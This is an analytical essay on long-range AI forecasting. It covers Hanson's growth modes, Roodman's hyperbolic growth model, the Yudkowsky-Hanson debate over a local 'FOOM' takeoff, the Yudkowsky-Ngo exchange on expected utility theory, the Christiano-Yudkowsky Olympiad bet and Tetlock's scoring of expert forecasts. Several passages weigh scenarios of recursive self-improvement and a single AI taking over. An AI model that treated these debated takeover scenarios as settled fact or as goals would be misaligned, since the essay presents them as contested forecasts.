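Hanson's main long-run pattern comes from economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) uses estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce) going back two million years. The older figures come from population estimates, because people lived near subsistence for most of history and output depended on their number. Hanson found that three periods of exponential growth, which he called modes, reproduced the 54 figures with an average error of 1.7%. For comparison, he added an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains over 550 million years.

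| Growth mode | Doubling time | Times faster than the mode before | Next doubling time if that speed-up happens again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson calculated the last column by dividing industry's doubling time, about 329 weeks, by each of the earlier speed-ups. An economy that doubled every two weeks would become more than 60 million times larger in a year. The three results are close together, and Hanson called his estimate remarkably precise. But only two of the speed-ups come from the human economy, in the transitions from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. The other compares the growth of brains with the growth of output, two quantities that Hanson says aren't directly comparable.

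The 6.3 years may also look odd, since the world economy has never doubled that fast. It comes from how Hanson combined the modes. If *x* is the output that the older mode would produce alone, and *y* is the output of the newer one, he set total output to

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. A large *a* gives a sudden switch to the faster mode, and an *a* close to zero a long, slow blend. The values estimated from the data were 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor, and 0.094 for the change to industry. On this account, the world was still in the middle of the industrial transition in 2000. Output was doubling about every 15 years, and the new mode wouldn't outweigh the old one until 2020.

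The forecast depends on the starting point. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson used the 15-year figure and described the two economic speed-ups as 250-fold and 60-fold. He forecast that after the next speed-up the economy would double in a week to a month. But 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. His range fits better with the 6.3 years as the starting point.

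The choice of formula matters more. Hanson also fitted the data with a sum of four exponentials, and the average error was 1.8%, hardly worse than before. This version needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, so some of its speed-ups are much smaller. The next doubling time could then be anything from about three weeks to four years. Two formulas that fit the past almost equally well therefore give forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 100.

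Neither version helps much with the date. Hanson supposed that each mode might last for a similar number of doublings. As of 2008, he counted nine for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, which would make the next transition overdue. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the transition would come around 2075.

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. Adding the exponentials predicted a 35-fold increase, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted a 22-fold increase, mainly because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late. It got industry's doubling time almost exactly right, though, so he concluded that such models predict the speed of growth better than the dates of transitions.

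Hanson's preferred numbers imply that world output should have grown about 2.7 times between 2000 and 2019, as growth sped up towards a doubling every six years. It only doubled, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). That error is fairly modest, but the model also wrongly predicted that growth would speed up.

None of this tests the rule that Hanson used to predict the next mode, but one can try the rule on the most recent mode, industry. If someone in 1700 had known the doubling time of farming and the two earlier speed-ups, the rule would have given an industrial doubling time of about four to six years. The world economy has doubled about every 15 years. The forecast would have been several times too fast, but much better than assuming that output would keep doubling every 900 years. This is still only one success, and Hanson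 chose the pattern after seeing the outcome.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, looked at much the same history and saw a single accelerating curve. His model has random shocks, but at its center is an equation in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × (size)ᴮ

Here *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, so each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46%. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and output reaches infinity on a finite date, for which his median estimate is 2047. He knows that infinite output is physically impossible, and takes the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. It might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

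Roodman also calls his forecast an outside view, and contrasts it with the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. So a forecaster who defers to the long history of growth can choose between Hanson's separate modes, with a jump at some uncertain date, and Roodman's single curve, on which farming and industry are small deviations. An older version of the curve gives some reason for caution. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 2,000 years of population figures and predicted an infinite population on November 13, 2026. Birth rates then fell around the world, and population growth has slowed to about 1% a year. The curve failed because the causes behind it changed, which is the reason Yudkowsky gave.

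Growth modes weren't a well-tested abstraction either. Economists had often used exponential growth to describe particular periods, but Hanson wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had formally modeled all of human history as a sequence of such periods. He was appropriately cautious about the result, telling Yudkowsky that the chance of the series not continuing was between a quarter and a half.

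Hanson had a separate reason for being confident that no single AI would take over. The first living things seem to have eliminated every other form of life, but early farmers and industrialists left plenty of room for others. He thought this was mainly because people could copy them. Rivals stay close together when information leaks between them and they share standards, and he expected both to be true of AI. So he could expect the world economy to double in weeks and still put the chance of a lone AI suddenly getting far ahead below 1%.

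### Yudkowsky's self-improving AI

Yudkowsky's abstraction was *optimization*, meaning a search that finds rare things that meet some standard. Evolution searches by keeping the organisms that reproduce best. Human brains search much faster, and can design in an afternoon what evolution wouldn't find in a million years. But people have barely been able to change how their own brains work. An AI could rewrite its own program, and the improved program might then be better at finding further improvements. Yudkowsky credited this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had called it an "intelligence explosion".

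Yudkowsky compared ordinary progress to a laborer pushing a wheelbarrow at a constant speed. If the wheelbarrow's speed instead depended on how far it had already gone, its progress would become exponential. He expected an AI to barely improve below some threshold and to improve explosively above it, which he summed up as "flat" or "FOOM".

A simple calculation shows how there could be a threshold in AI self-improvement. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to *r* more on average. If *r* is 0.9, a first round of 100 improvements leads to 90 more, then 81, and the total never goes above 1,000. If *r* is 1.1, the rounds keep getting larger, and the fiftieth is over a hundred times the size of the first. Researchers could therefore work for years on programs that improve themselves a little and stop, and then, after a small change, see one that keeps improving by larger and larger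 amounts.

Expecting a takeoff means believing that *r* will rise above 1 and stay there, even though the easiest improvements come first. It also requires knowing how long each round takes. Fifty rounds take about two days if each is an hour spent editing a program, but more than twelve years if each is three months spent training a new system. Yudkowsky's argument about causes makes it plausible that progress speeds up, but we can't derive *r* or the length of a round from it.

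Yudkowsky nonetheless expected a takeoff to last weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and to leave one AI far smarter than anything else around. This goes well beyond the loose conclusions his own method allowed. He did follow the method on timing, saying that nobody knew which decade the takeoff would happen in. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky hadn't worked out the argument in the detail that growth economists expect. They already study which innovations raise the growth rate and which merely raise output once, and Hanson wanted to know how Yudkowsky's distinction compared with theirs.

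The claim that the takeoff would be local also assumes that others won't adopt the AI's improvements before its faster growth lets it overtake them. Yudkowsky thought they couldn't, because in 2008 researchers were building AI in so many incompatible ways that an improvement to one program would be useless in most others. He even doubted that two AIs with the same design could easily exchange what they had learned, because each would store its concepts in its own form. Hanson expected the designs to converge, as they had for cars and most other technologies, and sharing to become easier.

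### Who did better?

These arguments contain predictions that people could check before any takeoff. 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, collected them in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* and scored them against the state of AI in 2023. To avoid picking famous hits or misses, 1a3orn used only the debate volume, which runs from 2008 to 2013. 1a3orn scored the predictions by asking whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's view would have left a believer more surprised by what happened.

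| Claim, worded so that Yudkowsky agrees with it | Who did better | 1a3orn's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc isn't a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | The best AI systems have no need of it |
| AI will come before emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little | AI was well on its way, though both men had been very unsure of dates |
| AIs won't easily share what they have learned | Hanson | Developers routinely reuse and combine trained networks |
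| Improvements to one AI project won't help others much | Hanson | Most projects use similar networks, so a better design helps them all |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Progress since 2012 has depended on far more computing |
| Human knowledge matters little beside the right architecture | Unclear | A Go program needed no human games, but language models need human text |
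| Simple architectures will generalize widely | Unclear | Yudkowsky doesn't clearly say this in the debate |

Overall, 1a3orn thinks Hanson did a little better, and could accept anything from a tie to a large win for him.

Cyc is a project to build AI by writing down common-sense facts by hand, in a form that a program can reason about. Its company lists 25 million such statements. Hanson thought that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they contained so little knowledge, and that people would have to enter more until the programs could read and learn for themselves. He expected serious AI projects to import what Cyc had. Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but he thought Cyc would turn out to contain almost no knowledge of the real world.

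Developers eventually skipped entering facts by hand. They trained large networks to predict the next word in enormous amounts of raw text, and the networks learned a great deal from it. Hanson was right that an AI would need to know a lot, but wrong about how it would learn it. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but he didn't foresee this approach either. He later said that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a simpler design and more general abilities than he had argued for.

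Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson thought most advances came when hardware became cheap enough to use old methods on a larger scale. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, fits Hanson's description well. Graphics chips let its developers train a much larger network than before in about a week. Over the next eight years, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months.

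Yudkowsky has since replied that researchers need so much computing because they aren't clever enough to do without it. That could be true. His claim was about what is possible, and no one has shown that a 1996 desktop can't run a mind. But a forecaster who relied on his view in 2008 would have watched the wrong thing for a decade, and it seems fair to count that against him.

Hanson's two wins on sharing are clear but overlap a good deal. Developers can adapt a network trained on one task to another, and can even average the internal numbers of two image generators that began as the same network and get a working mixture. Yudkowsky had expected even AIs of the same design to store their thoughts in effectively different languages. His defenders could point out that he was talking about AIs trading with one another, whereas people do the sharing now. The larger problem is that 1a3orn counts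 this and the transfer of improvements as separate claims, while saying that the two issues mirror each other. If they count as one, the clearer claims split two to two.

The verdict on the claims marked unclear depends heavily on their wording. In 2017 Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, supported his view of human knowledge. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. But the program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started, and language models need huge amounts of human writing. Yudkowsky also later said that he had argued against Hanson for something like simple architectures. 1a3orn searched the book for the passage and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky did say there that about ten insights, or even one or two, might separate AI from human ability. 1a3orn thinks progress has looked more like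 the hundreds of small improvements that Hanson expected.

Readers have objected to the scoring on other grounds. One reviewer thought 1a3orn had misread the current evidence in several places, but didn't say where. Another argued more generally that if people still dispute whether a prediction came true after its deadline, it may never have been much of a prediction. 1a3orn partly agrees, having found it painful to extract clear claims from 700 pages, and admits to skimming some of them. Richard Ngo had pressed Yudkowsky about the lack of clear predictions before 1a3orn wrote.

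1a3orn advises against leaning heavily on abstractions that haven't yet produced good predictions. Hanson's correct prediction about sharing between AIs supports this, because he based it on the ordinary history of technology. But he followed the same policy when he expected brain emulations to come first. He accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that programming an AI directly would take many decades, projected trends in hardware and brain scanning, and put emulation two to six decades away. Yudkowsky's correct prediction about Cyc is close to the historical case he couldn't think of in 2008. He reasoned about what was going on inside the program and reached a one-sided conclusion without a date. His worst predictions were more specific, about hardware and about how hard it would be for AIs to share.

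Most of these verdicts look much the same in October 2026. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the leading systems are still large neural networks that need vast amounts of computing. The question about human knowledge has become a little more open. Developers still begin with human text, but they now also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned.

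Companies say they now use AI to write much of the code for new AI, so part of the feedback loop that Yudkowsky described exists. Progress has been fast, but it has taken months and years, and several companies have systems of similar strength, which so far is closer to what Hanson expected. Yudkowsky could reply that no system has crossed the threshold yet, since his theory allows for a long period of unremarkable progress before a sudden jump. Hanson's next growth mode hasn't started either, and his forecast allows for decades of ordinary growth before it does.

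## Must a theory make successful predictions before it is trusted?

Years of ordinary progress can do little to confirm or refute Yudkowsky's account of self-improving AI. In September 2021 he and Richard Ngo discussed a related theory, which Yudkowsky uses to argue that powerful AI will be dangerous by default. Ngo asked what the theory had ever correctly predicted.

*Expected utility theory* describes how to choose when the results are uncertain. You give each outcome a value, called its utility, and a probability for each action you could take:

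expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of an outcome × its utility)

You then take the action with the highest total. A 90% chance of something worth 10 beats a certain 8, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. People who break the theory's rules can lose money. For example, a collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little for each swap to a stamp she prefers, and after three swaps she has her original stamp and less money. Yudkowsky thought working through a few dozen cases like this might teach someone the idea better than he could explain it.

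Yudkowsky concludes that an AI trained until it solves many new kinds of problem will tend to weigh outcomes and probabilities roughly as expected utility theory describes, whether or not it reasons about them explicitly. He calls steering towards outcomes *consequentialism*, and both he and Ngo thought a large amount of it would make an AI very dangerous. Yudkowsky treats expected utility as a *deep theory*, a compact theory that constrains many cases it wasn't built for. Thermodynamics is the standard example. Ngo wasn't sure whether expected utility theory was deep or shallow.

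### Old evidence and new predictions

Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo program as evidence. Evolution shaped human brains for life on the savanna, yet the same brains got people to the moon, so he argued that something simple in how people pursue goals must carry over to very unfamiliar problems. But the moon landings were already known, and Ngo was asking for *advance predictions*, which are made before the outcome is known and are specific enough to fail.

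Yudkowsky answered that deep theories seldom produce striking predictions, because people already know most of their consequences from experience. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, and a skeptic dismisses this as common sense. Yudkowsky thinks the skeptic has forgotten that if evolution hadn't shaped our minds, we might just as well have loved rolling down hills. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that someone who wants money will look for a way around a new rule that stops her from making it. Ngo replied that any theory could claim successes like that.

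Both have a point. For an ideal Bayesian, all that matters is how much more probable the theory makes the evidence than its rivals do, whether the evidence came before or after the theory. If a theory and its rivals each give some fact a probability of 30%, the fact favors neither. But an admirer of the theory who already knows the fact may convince himself that the theory gave it 90%, and wrongly triple the theory's odds. He can't do this if he has to write down the probability before he learns the fact. Ngo worried about this kind of error. He said that people smarter than either of them had badly misjudged how well a beautiful theory fitted data they already had.

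Yudkowsky also pointed out how little data there is. He counted only two major examples of general problem-solving, natural selection and human beings, and we have already seen what both did. Someone who refuses to draw conclusions from them will still have opinions about AI, based on some other theory that she hasn't examined. He compared himself to a man lost in a forest, who tries to work out which way is north without waiting for a tested theory of forests. He added that such a man shouldn't walk as confidently as someone with a map, and that he himself was less sure about AI than about perpetual motion machines. His argument is a good reason to use an untested theory when there is nothing better, but it doesn't establish how confident we should be in that theory.

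Yudkowsky suspected that Ngo wanted a public show of humility, the kind of modesty Yudkowsky had attacked in *Inadequate Equilibria*. He also thought people made this demand selectively. Ngo had brought up an essay on AI progress by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had looked for advance predictions there too. The complaint was fair, because a forecaster who tests only the theories she dislikes will end up with whichever theories she already preferred.

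Ngo denied that he was defending modesty. He later wrote that he cared about a kind of rigor that would be valuable even to someone who was the only person in the world. He was happy for Yudkowsky to trust his own intuitions, but asked what outsiders should believe if they don't have time to absorb and check them. His position seems right, and it doesn't depend on deferring to a majority. Someone who thinks every expert is wrong can still need a way to tell Yudkowsky's theory from the many others that people hold just as sincerely.

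Yudkowsky makes this harder by keeping some of his reasons private. In a later conversation in the same series, he and Ngo discussed how AI might reach general intelligence. Yudkowsky had specific ideas but thought that publishing them would be harmful if they were true, and that an argument based on them would be unsound if they were false. Ngo asked whether he had made any advance predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any and said that his model mostly didn't allow for them. Yet he does give weight to other people's advance predictions. He counted the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who helped build it, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of it.

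### A prediction about bacteria

The alignment researcher John Wentworth shared Yudkowsky's belief that people can learn to recognize a deep theory by its structure, before seeing all its successes. He advised anyone who couldn't see this to study some physics and economics and then look for uses of the ideas that don't resemble the textbook ones. This may be good training, but people who haven't done it still have to trust his judgment. When a reader asked him for a nontrivial prediction from expected utility theory, Wentworth gave one about bacteria.

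A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, fats for its membrane and other supplies. It can often turn one substance, A, into another, B, and also turn B back into A, which is useful when its surroundings change. Wentworth predicted that at any given time we can assign a value to each substance so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose that each conversion uses up one unit of energy, E. If both reactions are running, the values *v* have to satisfy

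v(B) ≥ v(A) + v(E) and v(A) ≥ v(B) + v(E)

Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2v(E), which is impossible if energy has any positive value. A cell that keeps both reactions going is like the collector with her stamps, because it spends energy on each swap and ends up where it started. The same reasoning applies to networks of many reactions, where the waste would be much harder to spot by common sense.

Wentworth made this prediction before seeing any data on it. He allowed for exceptions, but expected that biologists who investigated one would find the cell doing something useful that the model had left out. For instance, cells sometimes burn energy so they can respond quickly to a change.

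Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, thought this sounded like a theory people could keep believing even if it were wrong. He wanted to know which of its claims, if false, would refute it. Wentworth replied that the backup prediction could fail too. He said that if biologists studied an exception and found nothing useful going on, that would count heavily against the theory.

When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers looked for an unseen planet and found Neptune. They also looked for a planet to explain why Mercury strayed, but found nothing, and Newton's theory turned out to need replacing. Predicting an unseen cause to explain a theory's failure can therefore be a serious test, but only if people agree on how long to search before they blame the theory.

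Shimi later wrote a sympathetic account of what Yudkowsky means by deep knowledge. On Shimi's reading, it mainly rules things out. An engineer who knows thermodynamics can reject a perpetual motion machine without inspecting its gears, but she can't work out from thermodynamics alone which engine to build. Shimi also used Yudkowsky's example of Einstein, who had learned from the known laws of physics what a law of physics tends to look like. That ruled out so many equations that he could find his theory of gravity with very little new data. If this is what deep knowledge does, we should expect Yudkowsky to say that certain plans for making AI safe will fail, not to predict dates or growth rates.

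Ruling something out is still a prediction, and a theory earns more credit for it when rival theories gave the event a higher chance. Suppose a theory rules out an event by 2030, and the event doesn't happen by then. If the rival theories gave the event a 5% chance, the theory's odds should go up by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If they gave it an 80% chance, the odds should go up fivefold.

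Ngo asked Yudkowsky to name the least impressive technology that his model strongly ruled out before the end of the world. Yudkowsky eventually named an AI that could make two strawberries identical down to their cells. He thought the first AI able to do this would be the kind that ends the world. Hardly anyone expects such strawberries soon, so each year without them adds almost no support for his model.

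### A true theory can be the wrong one to use

One reader of the conversation gave thermodynamics as an example of a theory so well supported that an apparent exception wouldn't be a reason to doubt it. The reader wrote that thermodynamics predicts no engine can be more efficient than a Carnot engine, an ideal engine that runs on the temperature difference between a hot place and a cold one. If shown a more efficient engine, the reader would look for a hidden source of energy. Another reader pointed out that the limit applies only to heat engines.

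The correction matters a great deal. With temperatures measured from absolute zero, the limit is

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

A heat engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can convert at most half of the heat it absorbs into work. An electric motor isn't a heat engine, so this limit doesn't apply to it, and it can convert more than 90% of its electricity into work. An engineer who applied the 50% limit to the motor would get the wrong answer even though the theory behind the limit is true.

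Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction when he wrote to Ngo after the conversation. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and people came to trust it because it predicted where things would be. Probability theory is more like arithmetic, which people use to count things without first asking whether addition is true. Yudkowsky thought expected utility belonged with probability theory, and that Ngo should therefore ask how we know that a real thing comes close to the abstraction, rather than whether the abstraction is powerful.

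But then we need evidence that future AI systems will come close to it. Ngo also thought it was unclear what the theory even claims outside a few artificial settings. He compared it to applying fluid dynamics to the economy. Money flows and markets can be turbulent, but nobody should use the equations for water to forecast a recession. He wanted advance predictions mainly to distinguish a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor. A reader, dxu, replied that critics should have to show where the comparison with AI fails. Ngo thought this standard would admit too many theories, because people with grand theories connecting AI to capitalism or symbolic logic could make the same demand.

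Expected utility theory is especially prone to this problem because we can choose the utilities after seeing the behavior. Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money for the sake of honor. Yudkowsky could see honor as something that helps the agent reach its goals, even if the agent doesn't see it that way. That may be correct, but a theory that can explain both taking the money and refusing it predicts neither. To test the theory on an AI system, someone would have to infer the system's utilities from one set of tasks and then predict its choices in another. Success would be evidence that the theory describes that system. Wentworth's prediction can't provide such evidence, even if it holds for every bacterium, because natural selection has selected against wasteful cells for billions of years and AI developers train their systems in other ways.

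Yudkowsky's theory of AI self-improvement didn't anticipate how AI would progress after the 2008 debate. Rapid progress came from far more computing power rather than from AI rewriting itself. Yudkowsky told Ngo that this didn't refute the idea of self-improvement, but that he had overlooked another way to get powerful AI. Ngo answered that anyone who forecasts from a theory also assumes that nothing else will make the theory much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said people should learn to state that assumption explicitly.

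The assumption that a theory applies to the AI systems people actually build needs its own probability. If a forecaster is 95% sure that the theory is true, but only 50% sure that it would apply to those systems if true, she can be at most about 48% sure (0.95 × 0.5) of a conclusion that depends on both, unless she has other grounds for it.

### Christiano's lines

Christiano usually starts with measurements of how much effort goes into a technology and how much comes out, and he expects the relationship to continue unless there is a particular reason for it to break. His best-known forecast, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even the four-year doubling would be about six times as fast.

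Christiano reasons that if you can build something valuable now, you could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. That version would have been valuable too, so someone would have built it. There should therefore be AI that is mediocre at improving AI before there is AI that is excellent at it. Jumps can still happen where nobody has been trying. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it finally sets one up. Christiano expects few such leaps in AI because AI companies are trying hard to make their products useful.

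Yudkowsky answers that progress may look smooth only in hindsight, once somebody has found the right thing to measure. Suppose an AI's ability triples every year, on a scale where an average person scores 100. Its rise from 5 to 15 might lead to one obscure paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 would transform society. He also points out that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees, although their brains are alike in many ways. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could produce a large gain in those abilities. His reply answers much of the chimpanzee argument, but it doesn't show that AI companies are measuring the right thing.

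Christiano's method does make it easier for others to see when he is wrong. In the debate he guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year, and that its value would grow closer to twofold than tenfold a year. Yudkowsky's model allowed for large jumps in how many people used translation, but he didn't say how likely they were. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, and complained that Yudkowsky kept describing history as a series of surprises for people with Christiano's views without saying what would happen next.

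Yudkowsky said that he and Christiano would both extend straight lines over the next few years, and that their views differed only near the end. If so, what happens before then can't favor either view, because both assign it the same probability. Christiano found this plausible but thought they probably did disagree about the near future. If they didn't, he said, Yudkowsky shouldn't later claim those years as support for his view.

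### Shallow mathematics and sound science

In their later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to predict what AI would do with *shallow* thinking, meaning pattern-matching learned from huge numbers of examples. Yudkowsky expected science to need deep thinking, which for him includes throwing out old generalizations, working out which questions to ask and inventing new ways to represent them.

Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a test. Ngo suggested giving someone at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then comparing that person's answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned economics from a textbook. He also thought that rearranging other people's sentences about economics was about as relevant to scientific talent as a calculator's arithmetic. He didn't think acceptance by a journal would settle the matter either, because he recalled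 that MIT students had written a program whose computer-generated nonsense fooled reviewers.

Ngo made one prediction in advance, that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly." He expected AI to need new techniques for mathematics, though the change would be smaller than the one between chess and Go programs. Yudkowsky also had the sense that mathematics was shallower than science, but perhaps not as shallow as Go.

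Mathematics has been one of AI's quickest successes, and systems have gone well beyond school competitions. This supports the order both men expected, but it can't favor one over the other, because they agreed. It also doesn't show that the mathematics was shallow. Nobody had said how to tell a shallow proof from a deep one, so that part of Ngo's prediction can't really fail.

Yudkowsky's doubts about science had the same weakness. He was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 wouldn't start producing reasonable science papers that were correct. It didn't, but few people had expected it to, so he deserves only a little credit. He also said "largely 'nope'" about GPT-5, but he was imagining GPT-3 with more layers and more training. By the time GPT-5 appeared in 2025, OpenAI had also begun training models to reason through problems by trial and error, so GPT-5 was not quite the system he had in mind.

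Yudkowsky was less sure whether people would find some way to get science papers out of shallow systems within five years. Those five years end in late 2026, and AI systems built on language models do now contribute to research, especially in mathematics. But he had already wondered whether a system that did real science would have learned enough shallow things to add up to something deep. If every success counts as deep, no success can show that his doubt about shallow systems was wrong.

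The wording of a forecast can also protect it from being proved wrong. Yudkowsky told Ngo in September 2021 that he expected general AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized. Two months later he asked to replace "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if", or to call the prediction a very tentative guess. If the milder version is what he believed, he was right to correct it. But when someone says only that an event wouldn't surprise him, readers can't count it against him if the event doesn't happen.

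### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question with a deadline on which they disagreed. It was whether an AI would be good enough by 2025 to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six hard problems over two days. When someone told Yudkowsky in late 2021 that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a related challenge about an 8% chance, he said at least 16%.

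In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) published his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's odds on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said how he would change his mind if he lost. He had first put the chance of gold at 4%. He then went through ten past contests, imagining how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do. Gold looked possible in two of those years, possible but tough in four, and unlikely in the other four. He had also forgotten how often four correct solutions were enough for gold. He raised his estimate to 8%, and kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem in one of the contests.

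In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the model had worked under the same rules as the students: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language. Christiano accepted that he had lost.

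Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so it should double the odds in his favor:

new odds = old odds × (0.16 ÷ 0.08) = old odds × 2

Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would now put about 67% of her trust in Yudkowsky and 33% in Christiano, because the result doubled the odds in Yudkowsky's favor, which is one *bit* of evidence. If no AI had reached gold, the odds would have moved toward Christiano by a factor of only 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1, which is an eighth of a bit. Had Christiano stayed at 4%, the odds would have moved against him by a factor of four, and he would have lost two bits instead of one. He had raised his forecast to 8% after reading some old exam papers, which had nothing to do with his theory of AI progress.

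That should make us hesitate to apply the full factor of two to their approaches. Both men had thought about the question for a few hours at most, and Christiano later agreed that not updating much would be reasonable. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the two figures came from their general ways of forecasting, and a 75% chance that they were just guesses, in which case either approach would have given 12%. The result then had a probability of 13% on Yudkowsky's approach and 11% on Christiano's, so the odds between the two approaches change by a factor of only about 1.2.

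| Trust in Yudkowsky's approach before the result | After, if the odds double | After, if the figures were probably guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 54% |
| 25% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 18% | 12% |

These figures compare only Christiano and Yudkowsky. Neither thought a gold was likely, and a commenter on Christiano's post who put the chance at 30% did nearly twice as well as Yudkowsky by the same measure.

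The bet also tested very little of what they had been arguing about. Christiano noted beforehand that there was almost no trend in AI theorem-proving to extend, and that few people had invested in it, so a surprise there wouldn't count much against his belief in smooth progress. Yudkowsky didn't derive his 16% from expected utility theory either. Christiano thought that losing would mainly support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and would suggest that his own forecasts were too narrow.

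The contest was weak evidence about whose method to use, but he expected to learn more from it about AI itself. He had written that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds.

A forecaster who wants to choose between the methods needs many more questions. Even if 16% was the right probability, such a bet provides on average only about 0.05 bits of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, because usually there is no gold and the result slightly favors Christiano. Moving from equal trust to odds of ten to one takes about 3.3 bits, or nearly 70 such bets on unrelated questions. Fewer bets would be enough if the two disagreed more sharply, but in 2022 Christiano reported that they had looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and had found none that would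 clearly distinguish their views in time.

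## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet settled one question, but a forecaster would need dozens of settled questions to know which approach is more accurate. In other fields, researchers have scored thousands of old forecasts about governments, populations, chemicals and solar panels. Some of these forecasts came from experts, and others came from simple rules, such as assuming that a price will keep falling at its usual rate.

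### Experts and simple extrapolation

In the late twentieth century, Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts on politics and economics to give probabilities for events over the next one to five years, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts in that project struggled to do better in their own field than people from other fields did. They also had trouble beating simple extrapolation, which assumes that leaders will fall or policies change about as often as they did before. Tetlock never found that experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, although reviewers often summed up the results that way.

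Tetlock also sorted the experts by how they thought. *Hedgehogs* explained most events with one big theory, while *foxes* drew on many small ones. The foxes forecast more accurately, and the hedgehogs did worst on longer-range questions in their own specialties. This is a reason for caution about forecasting from a single deep theory, though nobody had tested the hedgehogs' theories the way astronomers tested Newton's. It doesn't count against simple models in general, because the experts also had trouble beating a rule simpler than any hedgehog's theory, that leaders will lose office as often as before. One likely reason is that the rule gives a single number, whereas a person with a big theory can usually make it support what she already expects.

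### Looking twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few questions about much longer periods. In 1988 he had 13 people judge how likely each of 21 countries and groups was to become an openly declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question about a similar list, and whether 40 national borders would change. By 2022 he and his colleagues could score the answers.

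They mainly used the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event 90% scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

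| | New nuclear powers | Changed borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Average score of specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average score of the other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score for always giving the average frequency | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |

The nuclear specialists did much better than the other forecasters, and they didn't simply predict proliferation everywhere. When they put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The border specialists had no such advantage. Both groups beat the base rate on borders, even though Tetlock and colleagues calculated the base rates from the outcomes, which nobody could have known in 1997.

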